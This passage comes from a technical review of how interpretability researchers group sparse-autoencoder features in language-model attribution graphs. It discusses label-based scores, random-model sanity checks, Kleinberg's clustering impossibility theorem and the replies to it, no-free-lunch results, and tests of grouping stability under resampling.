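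That problem should affect the human groups and the 50-feature run about equally, because both leave most of the graph ungrouped, so it doesn't explain the 14-point gap between them. A likelier cause is that the pipeline uses the same descriptions to form groups and to score them. It groups features with similar descriptions, and feature detection then tests whether a summary of those descriptions matches one of them. Human annotators can also group features by their edges and place in the graph, which may be good reasons for a group but don't appear in the descriptions.

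The text detection results fit this explanation. This test uses passages instead of feature descriptions, and the human annotators and the 50-feature run score almost the same on it. But the test may also be too easy to show which of two good groupings is better. Single features, each with its own description, reach only 85.4 percent, so the groups are close to the practical maximum.

Patel and colleagues tested the judge for bias by replacing GPT-5 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash and, separately, Claude Haiku 4.5. The order on feature detection stayed the same, with 65.7 percent against 93.3 percent under Gemini and 58.3 percent against 84.9 percent under Claude. This makes it unlikely that the result came only from a GPT-5 mini bias toward its own style. But changing the judge doesn't remove the advantage of using the same descriptions for both grouping and scoring.

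The score also depends on who writes the label. Arora and colleagues took eight groups that researchers had made by hand for the Dallas prompt, and compared an expert's descriptions with the best of 20 attempts by a language model. They scored each description by having another model predict the group's effects from it, then correlating the predictions with the actual effects. For the same "state" group, the expert's description scored 0.48 and the language model's scored 0.81.

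A good label also doesn't guarantee that a group's members do the same thing. The two Austin features have opposite effects on the answer, but a group containing both could still have a label that accurately describes the passages where they are active, and a judge could easily recognise those passages.

### Coherent labels for the wrong structure

The clearest example of a high score for an uninformative grouping comes from arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the result. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts, like "114+405=", to see whether groups for these steps appeared in Gemma-2-2B.

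Few of the pipeline's groups were named after an arithmetic mechanism. Their names included "plus signs", "digit tokens" and "year digits". A language model classified the names of all 1,885 groups, labeling 65 percent as surface tokens, 29 percent as the output of some number, and only 12 groups as arithmetic mechanisms. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 70 percent on text detection and 87 percent on feature detection, which is 20 points higher than the human annotators' feature detection score on their 15 graphs.

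Labels like "plus signs" and "digit tokens" wouldn't explain any method of addition, so the groupings are uninformative even if Gemma-2-2B adds in some other way and has no such paths. Patel and colleagues conclude that these scores measure whether a grouping is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

### Readable features in a random model

Something similar happens with single features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing, so it can't answer the Dallas question. If a label score detects learned computation, it should be much lower for such a model.

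Their main test was "fuzzing", in which a judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides from a feature's description whether the feature is active on those tokens. In the largest model they used, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in every layer they tested. In the small models, the random versions did noticeably worse. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

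A possible explanation is that a random model scrambles the same word in much the same way each time. A dictionary can therefore find a feature that is active only on the word "during", which is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random models. The label scores didn't reflect this difference in how abstract the features were.

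Fuzzing may itself be a poor test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions, and judged fuzzing unreliable under all four changes. But Heap and colleagues got similar results with a second test, in which the judge picks out whole passages. Van der Ben and colleagues found that kind of test the most stable of the four kinds they studied.

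A related experiment uses a trained language model but a partly random dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) fixed either the directions of the features or their activation patterns to random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Both results concern single features, but they also matter for groupings. If a random model has clean features for the words "Dallas", "capital" and "state", one could presumably sort them into clean groups with those names. These groups would get good label scores even though the model has no path from Dallas to Austin. The results don't show that features from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading and call the usual metrics "useful but insufficient proxies".

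Some label-based scores do better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares dictionary features for images with concepts that people had marked in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Its scores drop sharply when an untrained dictionary or random activations replace the trained dictionary. This result is encouraging, but the scores require a list of the right concepts in advance, and researchers are usually still trying to find that list for the intermediate steps of a language model.

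### Filters and sources of hypotheses

The best argument for these scores is that they can rule out groupings. Random groups score 22.1 percent on feature detection, while human and automated groups score at least 66 percent. If a group called "Texas" scored 25 percent, either the label would be wrong or the members would have little in common, and either would be a reason to distrust the diagram. The silhouette score likewise ruled out ADAG's weakest variants.

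Such a filter can also reject correct groups. The feature that is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan" would probably lower the Jordan group's label score, even if it contributes to the answer "basketball". A pair of features with opposite effects could form a real unit and still be hard to describe. So a low score justifies re-examining a group but not discarding it.

Scores for individual features are also noisier than averages. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best-scoring features under two random draws of examples from the same corpus. On three of their four tests, the two lists overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less. Average scores were much steadier. If groups behave like features in this respect, it's reasonable to compare two methods by their average scores over many graphs, but risky to pick the best group in one graph by its score.

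Patel and colleagues present their groupings as a way to generate hypotheses, which requires less evidence than claiming that the groupings are real computational units. Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents for 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for 585. They annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting each graph looked, read the top ten themselves, and found two that seemed worth following up.

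One graph was for the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2-2B continues with "Fork". The graph had groups for rivers and streams, although the prompt doesn't mention water. The model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been preparing to name a river before it wrote "Fork". The river groups could also be a side effect of "North Fork" being a common river name. Suppressing them and checking whether "Fork" becomes less likely would help decide between these explanations. The groups only need to be good enough to suggest that experiment.

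## What does Kleinberg's impossibility theorem rule out?

*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) lists three simple properties, which researchers usually call axioms, and proves that no clustering method can have all three. This is an obstacle to choosing methods by listing the properties that any sensible one should have and using only those that have them all. That approach would be more principled than relying on clustering scores, since each score favours its own kind of group.

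Kleinberg's theorem covers only some ways of grouping features, and several of the replies to it are quite convincing. The theorem does not show that clustering cannot be defined, though people often read it that way. If it did, there would be little point in asking whether a supernode is correct.

### Three axioms

In Kleinberg's theorem, a clustering function takes only the distances between all pairs of items and returns one grouping of them.

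Scale invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the grouping. This seems right when distances between features have no natural unit. For example, Cao and colleagues compute distances between a model's activations, so doubling all the activations would double every distance without making any two features more or less alike. The axiom is less compelling for similarities like those in ADAG, where 0 and 1 have fixed meanings, because a researcher might reasonably decide to join only features with a similarity above 0.9.

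Richness means that a method can produce any possible grouping, given a suitable table of distances. If a method could never separate the two opposed Austin features in the Dallas graph, we would learn nothing about the model when it grouped them together.

Consistency means that a function still returns the same grouping when the evidence for that grouping gets stronger. Here, stronger evidence means that some distances within groups shrink, some distances between groups grow, and the rest stay the same. For example, if researchers retrained a dictionary and the Texas features became more alike and less like the "capital" features, it would be odd for the Texas group to break up.

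### Why they conflict

The proof needs only three features. By richness, there is a table d₁ for which the function puts each feature in its own group, and a table d₂ for which it returns {1,2},{3}. We can multiply d₂ by a number large enough that every distance is at least as big as its counterpart in d₁. For instance, if all the distances in d₁ are 4, and d₂ has features 1 and 2 at distance 1 and feature 3 at distance 3 from both, multiplying d₂ by 4 gives distances of 4, 12 and 12.

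By scale invariance, the function must return {1,2},{3} for this enlarged table. But we can also get the enlarged table by increasing the distances in d₁. Every feature is alone in d₁, so all the distances are between groups, and by consistency, increasing them can't change the grouping. The function must therefore put each feature in its own group. It can't return both groupings, so no function satisfies all three axioms.

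Kleinberg also proved more generally that a scale-invariant and consistent function can never return a grouping for one table and a finer version of the same grouping for another. The problem therefore extends beyond the grouping in which every feature is alone, which nobody would draw in a diagram. *Morse Theory and an Impossibility Theorem for Graph Clustering* (Strazzeri and Sánchez-García, 2018) uses this general result to criticize the axioms.

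Their version of the proof works with four features. Suppose a function returns the groupings in the first two rows of this table:

| Table of distances | 1 to 2 | 3 to 1 and 2 | 4 to the others | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 5 | {1,2,3},{4} |
| Second | 2 | 5 | 5 | {1,2},{3},{4} |
| Third | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | ? |
| Third, multiplied by 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 12.5 | ? |

The third table differs from the first only in that features 1 and 2 are closer together, so by consistency the function returns {1,2,3},{4}. The last table differs from the second only in that feature 4 is further away, so the function returns {1,2},{3},{4}. But scale invariance requires these two results to be the same.

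The third table shows that the problem comes from nested features. Features 1 and 2 could both represent the English word "capital", feature 3 the same word in Turkish, and feature 4 "Dallas". Both groupings describe these features well, but the function can return only one.

### Satisfying two axioms out of three

Kleinberg used single linkage to show that any two of the axioms are compatible. This method links the closest pair of features, then the next closest pair, and so on, and groups features that are connected by a chain of links. The groups depend on when the linking stops.

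Take five features at positions 0, 1, 9, 10 and 30 on a line. With suitable settings, three different stopping rules all give {0,1},{9,10},{30}, but each rule breaks one axiom:

| Stop linking when | Axiom it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups remain | Richness | The method can never return two groups or four |
| The next link is longer than 2 | Scale invariance | If all distances triple, every feature is alone |
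| The next link is longer than a fifth of the largest distance | Consistency | If the last feature moves from 30 to 100, the limit rises from 6 to 20, and the first four features merge |

Grouping features as in the last row is risky because one unusual feature can change how all the others are grouped. The popular k-means algorithm breaks the richness axiom, because the user fixes the number of groups, and also the consistency axiom, as Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2018) explain in *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior*.

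A method can satisfy two of the axioms without being sensible. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (Kłopotek and Kłopotek, 2022) describes a function that numbers all possible groupings, divides the smallest distance by the largest, and uses the result to pick a grouping from the list. The function is rich and scale-invariant but useless. The paper takes this as an argument against richness, since there are too many possible groupings to search. Even the 21 features in the manual grouping of the Dallas graph can be divided in about 475 trillion ways. But a rich method doesn't have to search them all. Single linkage with the last stopping rule in the table, for example, is rich and fast.

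### Which ways of grouping features the theorem covers

The theorem applies to a procedure only if it uses only distances, returns exactly one grouping, and works for every possible table of distances. Cao and colleagues' method meets these conditions once its distances have been computed, and so does the clustering step of ADAG. In both, the researcher chooses the number of groups, so neither satisfies richness. The theorem does not cover Patel and colleagues' pipeline, Birardi and Paulo's rules, or human annotators, because they all use information other than distances.

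The theorem concerns how one clustering function behaves across many different tables, so it also doesn't imply that a particular set of features has no correct grouping. If a model's later layers respond only to the total of the three "Digital" features that Ameisen and colleagues found, those features form a unit, regardless of how a clustering function groups them.

Interventions provide information that a table of distances may lack. Two models could have the same distances between the same four features, even though later layers respond to the total of features 1 and 2 in one model and to each feature separately in the other. A clustering function has to return the same grouping for both models, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. A researcher could tell them apart by checking whether raising feature 2 makes up for lowering feature 1. Kleinberg's theorem doesn't cover this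 procedure, but it would apply if the researcher converted the results of many interventions into a table of distances and gave only that table to a clustering function.

A grouping method isn't good just because the theorem doesn't apply to it. For example, the theorem also doesn't apply to grouping features by the first letter of their labels.

### The case against consistency

Most critics of the theorem object to its consistency axiom. *Measures of Clustering Quality* (Ackerman and Ben-David, 2008) gives an example in which the data start in six clear groups, but three groups describe the data better after a change that should only strengthen the six.

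Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2022) give a similar numerical example. They generated points from eight bell-shaped clouds and clustered them with k-means. Two groups accounted for 49.5 percent of the spread in the data, and eight accounted for 94 percent. After they moved the eight groups further apart, but unevenly, two groups accounted for 78 percent and four for 96 percent. A standard rule for choosing the number of groups gave eight before the move and two after it.

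New groups can also appear inside an old one. Suppose a Texas group contains several features for the state's name and several for its laws. If the features within each kind become almost identical while the distance between the two kinds stays the same, at some point we should probably split the group. Consistency forbids that split, which seems a good reason to reject the axiom in its original form.

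Kłopotek and Kłopotek report a proof by Ackerman and colleagues that the contradiction remains even if we keep only half of the axiom, whether that half lets us move groups apart or pull members of a group together. The proof with three features already shows the first result, because it only moves groups apart. To show the second, we can run the proof in reverse, starting from a table that gives one large group and shrinking another table until all its distances are smaller than those in the first.

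The contradiction disappears if consistency is weakened so that the new grouping may be finer or coarser than the old one. Kleinberg himself doubted consistency and noted that this weaker version is compatible with the other two axioms in his original paper, as Arias-Castro and Coda (2024) recount in *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering*. If the groups may split but not merge, the contradiction returns, but we can remove it by no longer requiring that the method be able to put every feature in its own group. Single linkage then works if it joins features that are, say, up to twice as far apart as the closest pair. Dropping this requirement probably matters little for features, because dictionaries contain so many near-duplicates that at least one pair is likely to belong together.

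In *Clustering Redemption Beyond the Impossibility of Kleinberg's Axioms*, Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018) require the grouping to stay the same only if the best number of groups stays the same. To find this number, they compute C(k), the lowest value of the clustering objective for k groups, and choose the k that maximises C(k − 1)/C(k). For single linkage, the objective is the total length of the links within groups. In the example with five features on a line, C(1) to C(4) are 30, 10, 2 and 1. The ratios for two, three and four groups are therefore 3, 5 and 2, so the method chooses three groups.

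Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that single linkage satisfies all three axioms in this revised form. But the revision permits quite large changes. If the last feature moves from 30 to 100, C(1) rises to 100, the ratio for two groups becomes 10, and the first four features merge. This would violate the original axiom, but the revised one allows it because the number of groups has changed.

### Scoring groupings instead of choosing one

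Ackerman and Ben-David argue that the contradiction comes from asking for a function that picks a single grouping. They propose axioms for quality measures instead, which give a score to each grouping, as the silhouette does. Their versions of the axioms are:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change a grouping's score.
- Richness: every grouping has some table of distances for which it scores best, except the trivial ones with a single group or with every item alone.
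- Consistency: strengthening the evidence for a grouping never makes its score worse.

The new consistency axiom allows a rival grouping to improve faster than the original and overtake it. This removes the contradiction, and Ackerman and Ben-David give several measures that satisfy all the axioms. One is the weakest link, which is the longest link needed to chain together the features within any group, divided by the shortest distance between groups. Another is the relative margin, which uses one representative from each group. It divides every other feature's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest, and averages the results. The relative margin is the lowest average that any choice of representatives gives. For both measures, a lower value means a better grouping.

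We can compute these for the five features on a line as the last one moves away:

| Position of the last feature | Weakest link, three groups | Weakest link, two groups | Relative margin, three groups | Relative margin, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.125 | 0.400 | 0.111 | 0.209 |
| 60 | 0.125 | 0.160 | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.111 | 0.061 |

The three groups are {0,1}, {9,10} and the last feature. The two groups are {0,1,9,10} and the last feature. The score for three groups never gets worse, but the score for two groups improves until it is better than the score for three. The revised axiom allows this change from three groups to two, which seems a reasonable description of what happened to the data.

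In the middle row, where the last feature is at 60, three groups score best on weakest link and two groups score best on relative margin. Both measures satisfy all the axioms, so the axioms give no basis for choosing between them. Ackerman and Ben-David showed that axioms for clustering can be consistent, but they don't claim that theirs single out one measure. They also had to add a fourth axiom, that a score must not depend on which particular items are involved. Without it, a measure could double its score whenever two specific features were in different groups.

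### Fixing the number of groups

Another reply keeps consistency as it is and weakens richness. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (Zadeh and Ben-David, 2012) gives the function the number of groups, k, along with the distances. The function then only has to be able to return every grouping with exactly k groups. This avoids the contradiction, because one grouping can't be a finer version of another with the same number of groups.

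Single linkage and a method that minimises the sum of all distances within groups both satisfy the resulting axioms, but they can return different results. Zadeh and Ben-David add a condition that only single linkage meets, which is that the grouping may depend only on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects all the items. They think this suits items that have been copied many times with small changes, such as folk tales or DNA, where a chain of similar items suggests a common ancestor.

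It is less clear that features are like this. A feature for the name "Texas" may resemble one for Texas law, which may resemble one for contract law, and single linkage could put all three in the same group. The larger problem is that researchers don't know k. Arora and colleagues chose it by hand, and Birardi and Paulo's statistical checks gave different numbers. Fixing k avoids the contradiction, but it assumes the number of groups, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out.

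### Graphs

Kleinberg's theorem assumes a distance between every pair of items, but an attribution graph has edges between only some pairs of features. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García extended the theorem to graphs in which only some pairs have a distance. They weakened richness to cover only groupings in which each group is connected by edges, and the contradiction remained for any connected graph with at least three nodes. Their result applies to undirected edges with positive lengths, so researchers would first have to convert the edges of an attribution graph, which have directions and can be negative.

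They also proposed a revised axiom, monotonic consistency, in which a single rule η stretches every distance between groups and its inverse shrinks every distance within groups. If η doubles distances, for instance, distances between groups double and those within groups halve. One can therefore no longer tighten each half of a group while leaving the halves as far apart as before.

This axiom is compatible with Kleinberg's other two, and the proof uses a method called Morse clustering. The researcher numbers the features, then draws an arrow from each feature to its nearest neighbour, but only if that neighbour is unique and has a higher number. Features whose arrows lead to the same endpoint form a group.

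The method's weakness is that its groups depend on how the features are numbered. For example, if features at positions 0, 1 and 3 are numbered from left to right, the feature at 0 points to the one at 1 and the other two point nowhere, so the groups are {0,1} and {3}. If we instead number the feature at 3 first, the one at 0 second and the one at 1 third, both outer features point to the middle one and all three form a single group. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García use an arbitrary numbering only for the theory. In practice, they would rank items by something meaningful, such as how many connections each one has. Features might naturally be ranked by their influence on the output, but the method would then use more than distances.

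Clustering may not need distances. In *Axioms for Clustering Simple Unweighted Graphs*, Willson and Warnow (2023) adapted Kleinberg's axioms to graphs whose edges have no lengths and added three more. They proved that clustering under the Constant Potts Model satisfies all of them, so the axioms don't contradict each other in this setting. Modularity, a popular alternative, fails many of them. The Constant Potts Model raises a group's score for each edge inside it and subtracts a fixed penalty for each pair of members. Someone still has to choose that penalty, and a higher one gives smaller, denser groups.

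### Trees of groups

The four-feature version of Kleinberg's proof suggests a more direct way to avoid the impossibility result. If both {1,2} and {1,2,3} describe the data well, a method could return both. Hierarchical clustering does this by returning a tree of groups, in which two groups share members only if one contains the other.

*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proves that the contradiction disappears when a method returns a tree of groups and the conditions are adapted to trees. Richness now requires that, for every grouping, some table of distances produces a tree containing all its groups. Consistency requires that if a tree contains all the groups of a grouping, they remain when the evidence for that grouping gets stronger. New groups may appear inside or around them, so the tree can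 show a split in the Texas group without losing the Texas group. The paper also requires that the result not depend on the order in which the features are listed, which would exclude Morse clustering with an arbitrary numbering.

Earlier work on hierarchical clustering also seemed to avoid Kleinberg's impossibility result, but Arias-Castro and Coda found the connection unclear because its axioms were not very close to his. The new axioms are much closer. Single linkage satisfies them if it joins all tied pairs at once, but several other standard methods for building trees, including average linkage and Ward's method, do not. Cao and colleagues build their groups by repeated merging, which in effect computes part of a tree and keeps one level of it. Whether such a tree satisfies the axioms depends on how they measure the distance between two groups.

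Infinitely many methods satisfy the axioms, and some of them return groups that can't belong to the same tree. But their differences are limited. A group's ratio is the largest distance within it divided by the smallest distance from any member to an outsider. For any finite collection of these methods, all of them return every group whose ratio is below some shared threshold. Kuroda and colleagues also require that if the distances already correspond exactly to a tree, the method must return that tree. The threshold is then 1 for every method. In the example with five features on a line, the ratios are 1/8 for {0,1}, 1/8 for {9,10} and 10/20 for {0,1,9,10}, so every such method returns these three groups.

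This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to find groups that don't depend on the method. Still, given ADAG's low silhouette scores, many groups of features may be too poorly separated to benefit from it. A threshold of 1 also makes the tree very sensitive to noise. If every distance is 1 except one pair of features at 0.9999999999, all of these methods must put that pair in a group of its own.

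A tree also does not determine which of its groups should become nodes in a diagram. In the example, a researcher could draw {0,1} and {9,10} as two supernodes or {0,1,9,10} as one. The choice can differ between branches, so one diagram might split the "capital" features by language but keep all the Texas features together. Kuroda and colleagues point out that no automatic rule for this choice can satisfy all three of Kleinberg's original axioms, because the tree and the rule together would form an ordinary clustering function. Researchers can show the whole tree, accept a rule that breaks one axiom, or use other information, such as intervention results or the level of detail their question requires.

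A tree also cannot resolve a conflict between two measures of similarity. In the earlier example with features A, B and C, grouping by passages gave {A,C}, while grouping by causes and effects gave {A,B}. These groups share A, but neither contains the other, so no tree can include both.

### No free lunch

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) proved a different theorem, about accuracy, in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*. Community detection means dividing the nodes of a network into groups based on its links. They proved that every method is equally accurate when averaged over all possible community detection problems, so a method that beats another on some problems must do worse on others. Researchers call results like this "no free lunch" theorems. The proof also applies to clustering in general.

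*An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection* (McCarthy, Chen and Ebner, 2019) shows that Peel and colleagues' original result holds only approximately because of how they measured accuracy, though the error shrinks as the network grows. The paper corrects the measure and proves an exact version, which also covers clustering with a fixed number of groups.

The average gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including ones where the correct grouping puts one Texas feature with a comma feature and leaves out every other Texas feature. These problems presumably don't all arise equally often in language models. Peel and colleagues stress that one method can be better than the others on a restricted class of problems, if its assumptions match how the data were generated. So one method may well be best for grouping features in language models, but to identify it, researchers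 need to know something about how models use their features, and they can't get this from the clustering method itself.

Peel and colleagues also proved that a network doesn't determine its correct communities, because different processes with different true groups can produce the same network. Their example is a karate club whose 34 members split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers often test algorithms on the club's friendship network and treat the factions as the right answer. But one standard statistical model fits the network better when it separates a few well-connected leaders from their followers. A modified model, which allows for some members having more friends than others, gives groups closer to the factions, so it looks better when judged by them. If researchers had known only which members held office in the club, the original model might have looked better on the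 same network.

Hand-made supernodes can mislead researchers in the same way as the factions. If an automated method disagrees with the annotators about the Dallas graph, the method may be wrong, the annotators may have chosen groups that play no part in the model's computation, or the two groupings may reflect different aspects of that computation, such as what the features are about and what they do to the output. The disagreement alone doesn't show which is true.

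## Does a grouping that survives resampling deserve trust?

Another way to judge a grouping is to repeat the analysis with slightly different data, dictionaries or settings and see how far the groups stay the same. This test of stability doesn't require anyone to define a good group in advance. If the Texas group disappears whenever the annotator looks at a different sample of text, it's hard to believe that the group belongs to the model. But a group that keeps coming back may still be wrong.

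### How to resample

Most stability tests follow a similar plan. The statistician Christian Hennig's version, from *Cluster-Wise Assessment of Cluster Stability* (2007), gives each group its own score:

1. Draw a new random sample of the items, as large as the original and with repeats allowed. On average, about 63 percent of the original items appear in it.
2. Run the same clustering method on the new sample.
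3. For each original group, find the new group that overlaps with it most.
4. Divide the number of items in both groups by the number in either one, ignoring items that are not in the new sample. This is the Jaccard similarity.
5. Repeat this many times and average the results for each group.

Suppose a Texas group has ten features, and six of them appear in a new sample. If the best-matching new group contains five of those six and one other feature, the Jaccard similarity is 5/7, or about 0.71. Hennig's rule of thumb is that a stable group should average at least 0.75, and that researchers shouldn't trust a group that averages below 0.6.

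Prediction strength, which Robert Tibshirani and Guenther Walther proposed in 2005, helps choose the number of groups, k. The researcher splits the items into a training half and a test half, clusters each half into k groups, and then assigns the test items to the nearest training centres. For each test group, the researcher computes the share of its pairs of items that the training centres also put in the same group. If the training centres divide a test group of five into four and one, six of its ten pairs stay together, so its share is 0.6. The prediction strength is the lowest share of any test group, averaged over several splits. Tibshirani and Walther suggest taking the largest k for which it stays above about 0.8.

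The size of the change to the data also matters. von Luxburg (2010) points out in *Clustering stability* that a very small change gives the same grouping every time, while a very large one destroys the structure the researcher is looking for. Instability also tends to rise with the number of groups, even in data that have no clusters, so raw scores for 5 groups and 50 groups aren't directly comparable.

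### Stable but wrong

Suppose some features lie on a line in three tight groups of equal size. Features for the name "Texas" are near 0, features for Texas law are near 4, and features for "capital" are near 20. The model uses these as three separate units, but a researcher asks k-means for two groups. The algorithm looks for the grouping with the smallest average squared distance between features and their group's centre:

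| Two groups | Centres | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Name and law together, "capital" alone | 2 and 20 | 2.7 |
| Name alone, law and "capital" together | 0 and 12 | 42.7 |

The first grouping is so much better that almost any reasonable sample will produce it. It would do very well on both Hennig's test and prediction strength, although it merges two of the model's units.

If we move the law features to 10, merging them with either neighbour gives an average squared distance of 16.7. Which merger is chosen then depends on small random differences between samples, so the result is unstable. Only the spacing differs between the two cases, since both have three real groups and the researcher asks for two in each.

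Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved a general version of this in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006). They define instability as the average disagreement between the groupings of two independent samples, where disagreement is the share of pairs that one grouping joins and the other separates. Their theorem covers methods that minimise an objective function, such as k-means. If a single grouping minimises the objective for the whole population, instability falls to zero as the samples grow.

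The proof is short. With enough data, the grouping from a sample almost always has a cost close to the lowest possible one. If only one grouping and its near-copies have such a low cost, the groupings from two samples must both be close to it, and therefore close to each other. This argument works for any k, even if k is the wrong number of groups. Ben-David and colleagues also proved that instability remains when the data have a symmetry that turns each best grouping into a different one. They have similar results for two versions of spectral clustering, the type of method that ADAG uses.

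A grouping can survive resampling even when it has the wrong number of groups. If points are spread evenly over one interval, there are no clusters, but k-means is stable for every k because cutting the interval into k equal pieces is always the unique best solution. If the points instead form two equal blocks and k is 3, the algorithm has to split one block, and either choice is equally good, so the result is unstable. If one block holds slightly more of the points, the tie disappears and the algorithm splits that block every time, which makes the wrong number of groups stable. Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so with enough data almost any k could look stable.

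A method can also be stable because it ignores the data. Grouping features by the first letter of their labels gives the same result for every sample of text, as long as the labels don't change.

### A partial defence

The theorem assumes that the algorithm always finds the best grouping. In practice, k-means starts from random centres and can stop at a grouping that is better only than similar ones. Von Luxburg distinguishes jittering, where the boundaries between groups shift slightly from sample to sample, from jumping, where the algorithm ends at a quite different grouping. She thinks jumping usually has a larger effect on stability, and jumping does depend on whether k is too large.

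When the data form two well-separated clouds of points and the starting centres are spread out so that each cloud gets at least one, clustering with two centres is stable because each centre stays in its own cloud. With three centres, the extra one starts in each cloud about half the time and stays there, so different runs split different clouds. Von Luxburg describes a proof of this for two bell-shaped clouds on a line and expects it to hold more generally.

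The defence doesn't extend to values of k that are too small. Von Luxburg gives an example with three clouds, one of them 10 units from a second and 14 from a third. When the clouds have equal weight and k is 2, k-means nearly always merges the closer pair, a result that is stable but wrong. When one cloud has 60 percent of the weight, k-means sometimes merges one pair and sometimes the other. In the Texas features example, it reaches the same wrong answer wherever in the data its two centres start.

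Stability tests are better at detecting too many groups than too few. If a Texas group splits differently on every run, the researcher should probably leave it whole. But a Texas group that appears in every run could still be two units that happen to be close together.

Von Luxburg expects even this limited use of stability to work for roughly 10 groups but not for 100, and only if the groups are compact. Arora and colleagues' 64 groups for state capitals are uncomfortably close to the range where she expects it to fail. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) also concluded that, without strong assumptions about the data, nobody can guarantee that the stability measured on a limited sample is close to the true value.

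### What to vary for model features

Statisticians resample items because they treat them as random draws from a larger population. The features in an attribution graph are not random draws. They come from a fixed dictionary, and pruning has kept the most influential ones. It makes more sense to vary the choices that led to the grouping, and these choices don't all put the same demands on a real unit:

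| What changes | Are the features the same? | What a real unit should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of text, random start or annotator | Yes | Its members |
| Thresholds in the grouping rules | Yes | Its members, except perhaps borderline ones |
| Pruning threshold | Some appear or disappear | The remaining members should stay together |
| Wording of the prompt | Mostly | The members that are still active should stay together |
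| Task | Partly | Perhaps nothing |
| Dictionary seed or size | No | Its role in the computation, but not its members |

The row about tasks is lenient because a group that breaks up on a new task isn't necessarily wrong on the old one. In Ameisen and colleagues' acronym prompt, for example, the three "Digital" features are interchangeable because the acronym needs only the initial D. On a prompt where the model has to copy the word with its original capitals, later layers might well treat the three differently, so they could be one unit on the first task and three on the second.

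### Thresholds, annotators and prompts

Birardi and Paulo provide the most direct evidence on thresholds, though their paper is inconsistent about whether they tested threshold sensitivity. The main text lists it as "unmeasured", while an appendix reports that moving each of the four main thresholds by 10 percent changed the class of between 0.05 and 1.5 percent of features, or at most about 120 of roughly 8,000. Perhaps the main text refers to a test of the full method, since the appendix covers only the four roles and moves one threshold at a time. It is reassuring that so few features changed class, but the appendix doesn't show how many groups gained or lost members.

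A method's design can also keep its groups stable when the pruning threshold changes. Patel and colleagues' method rarely starts a new group after its first pass, so keeping more features will tend to enlarge the existing groups, even if the extra features support a different grouping. A fairer test would give the method the features in a different order.

There is less evidence about how consistently annotators group features. One person made the published manual grouping of the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, so it can't show how much a second person's grouping would differ. Having people repeat the work is expensive, but at Patel and colleagues' price of about 5 cents for a small graph, a researcher could have a language model annotate it 20 times for a dollar and keep only the features that nearly always end up together. This would measure the consistency of only one language model, though,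 and that model might make the same mistakes each time.

For prompts, Birardi and Paulo looked at features that appear in the graphs of two different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland, and checked whether they went into the same group both times:

| Prompts about | Same group | Matching group for the other entity | Unrelated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% |
| Paintings | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% |
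| Products | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Books | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% |

They suspect that the high figure for unrelated groups in the books domain comes partly from trouble with matching literary names. The middle column includes fifteen features that were in "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and in "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph. These features stayed together, so in one sense their group survived and only its name changed. But a feature that belongs in both groups can't specifically mean "Austin". It may promote state capitals in general, or whatever answer the model has already worked out. Repeating the analysis on a second prompt can therefore correct a label even when the group is stable.

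Changing the wording while keeping Dallas would be a stricter test, because the model presumably does much the same thing both times. The same paper reports that graphs for differently worded prompts share between 29 and 47 percent of their features, but the figures probably come from comparing different states, not different wordings of one question. The paper counts 1,225 pairs for state capitals, which is exactly the number of pairs among 50 states.

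### When the dictionary changes

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their seeds. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent of their features across seeds. Some older types of autoencoder were more consistent.

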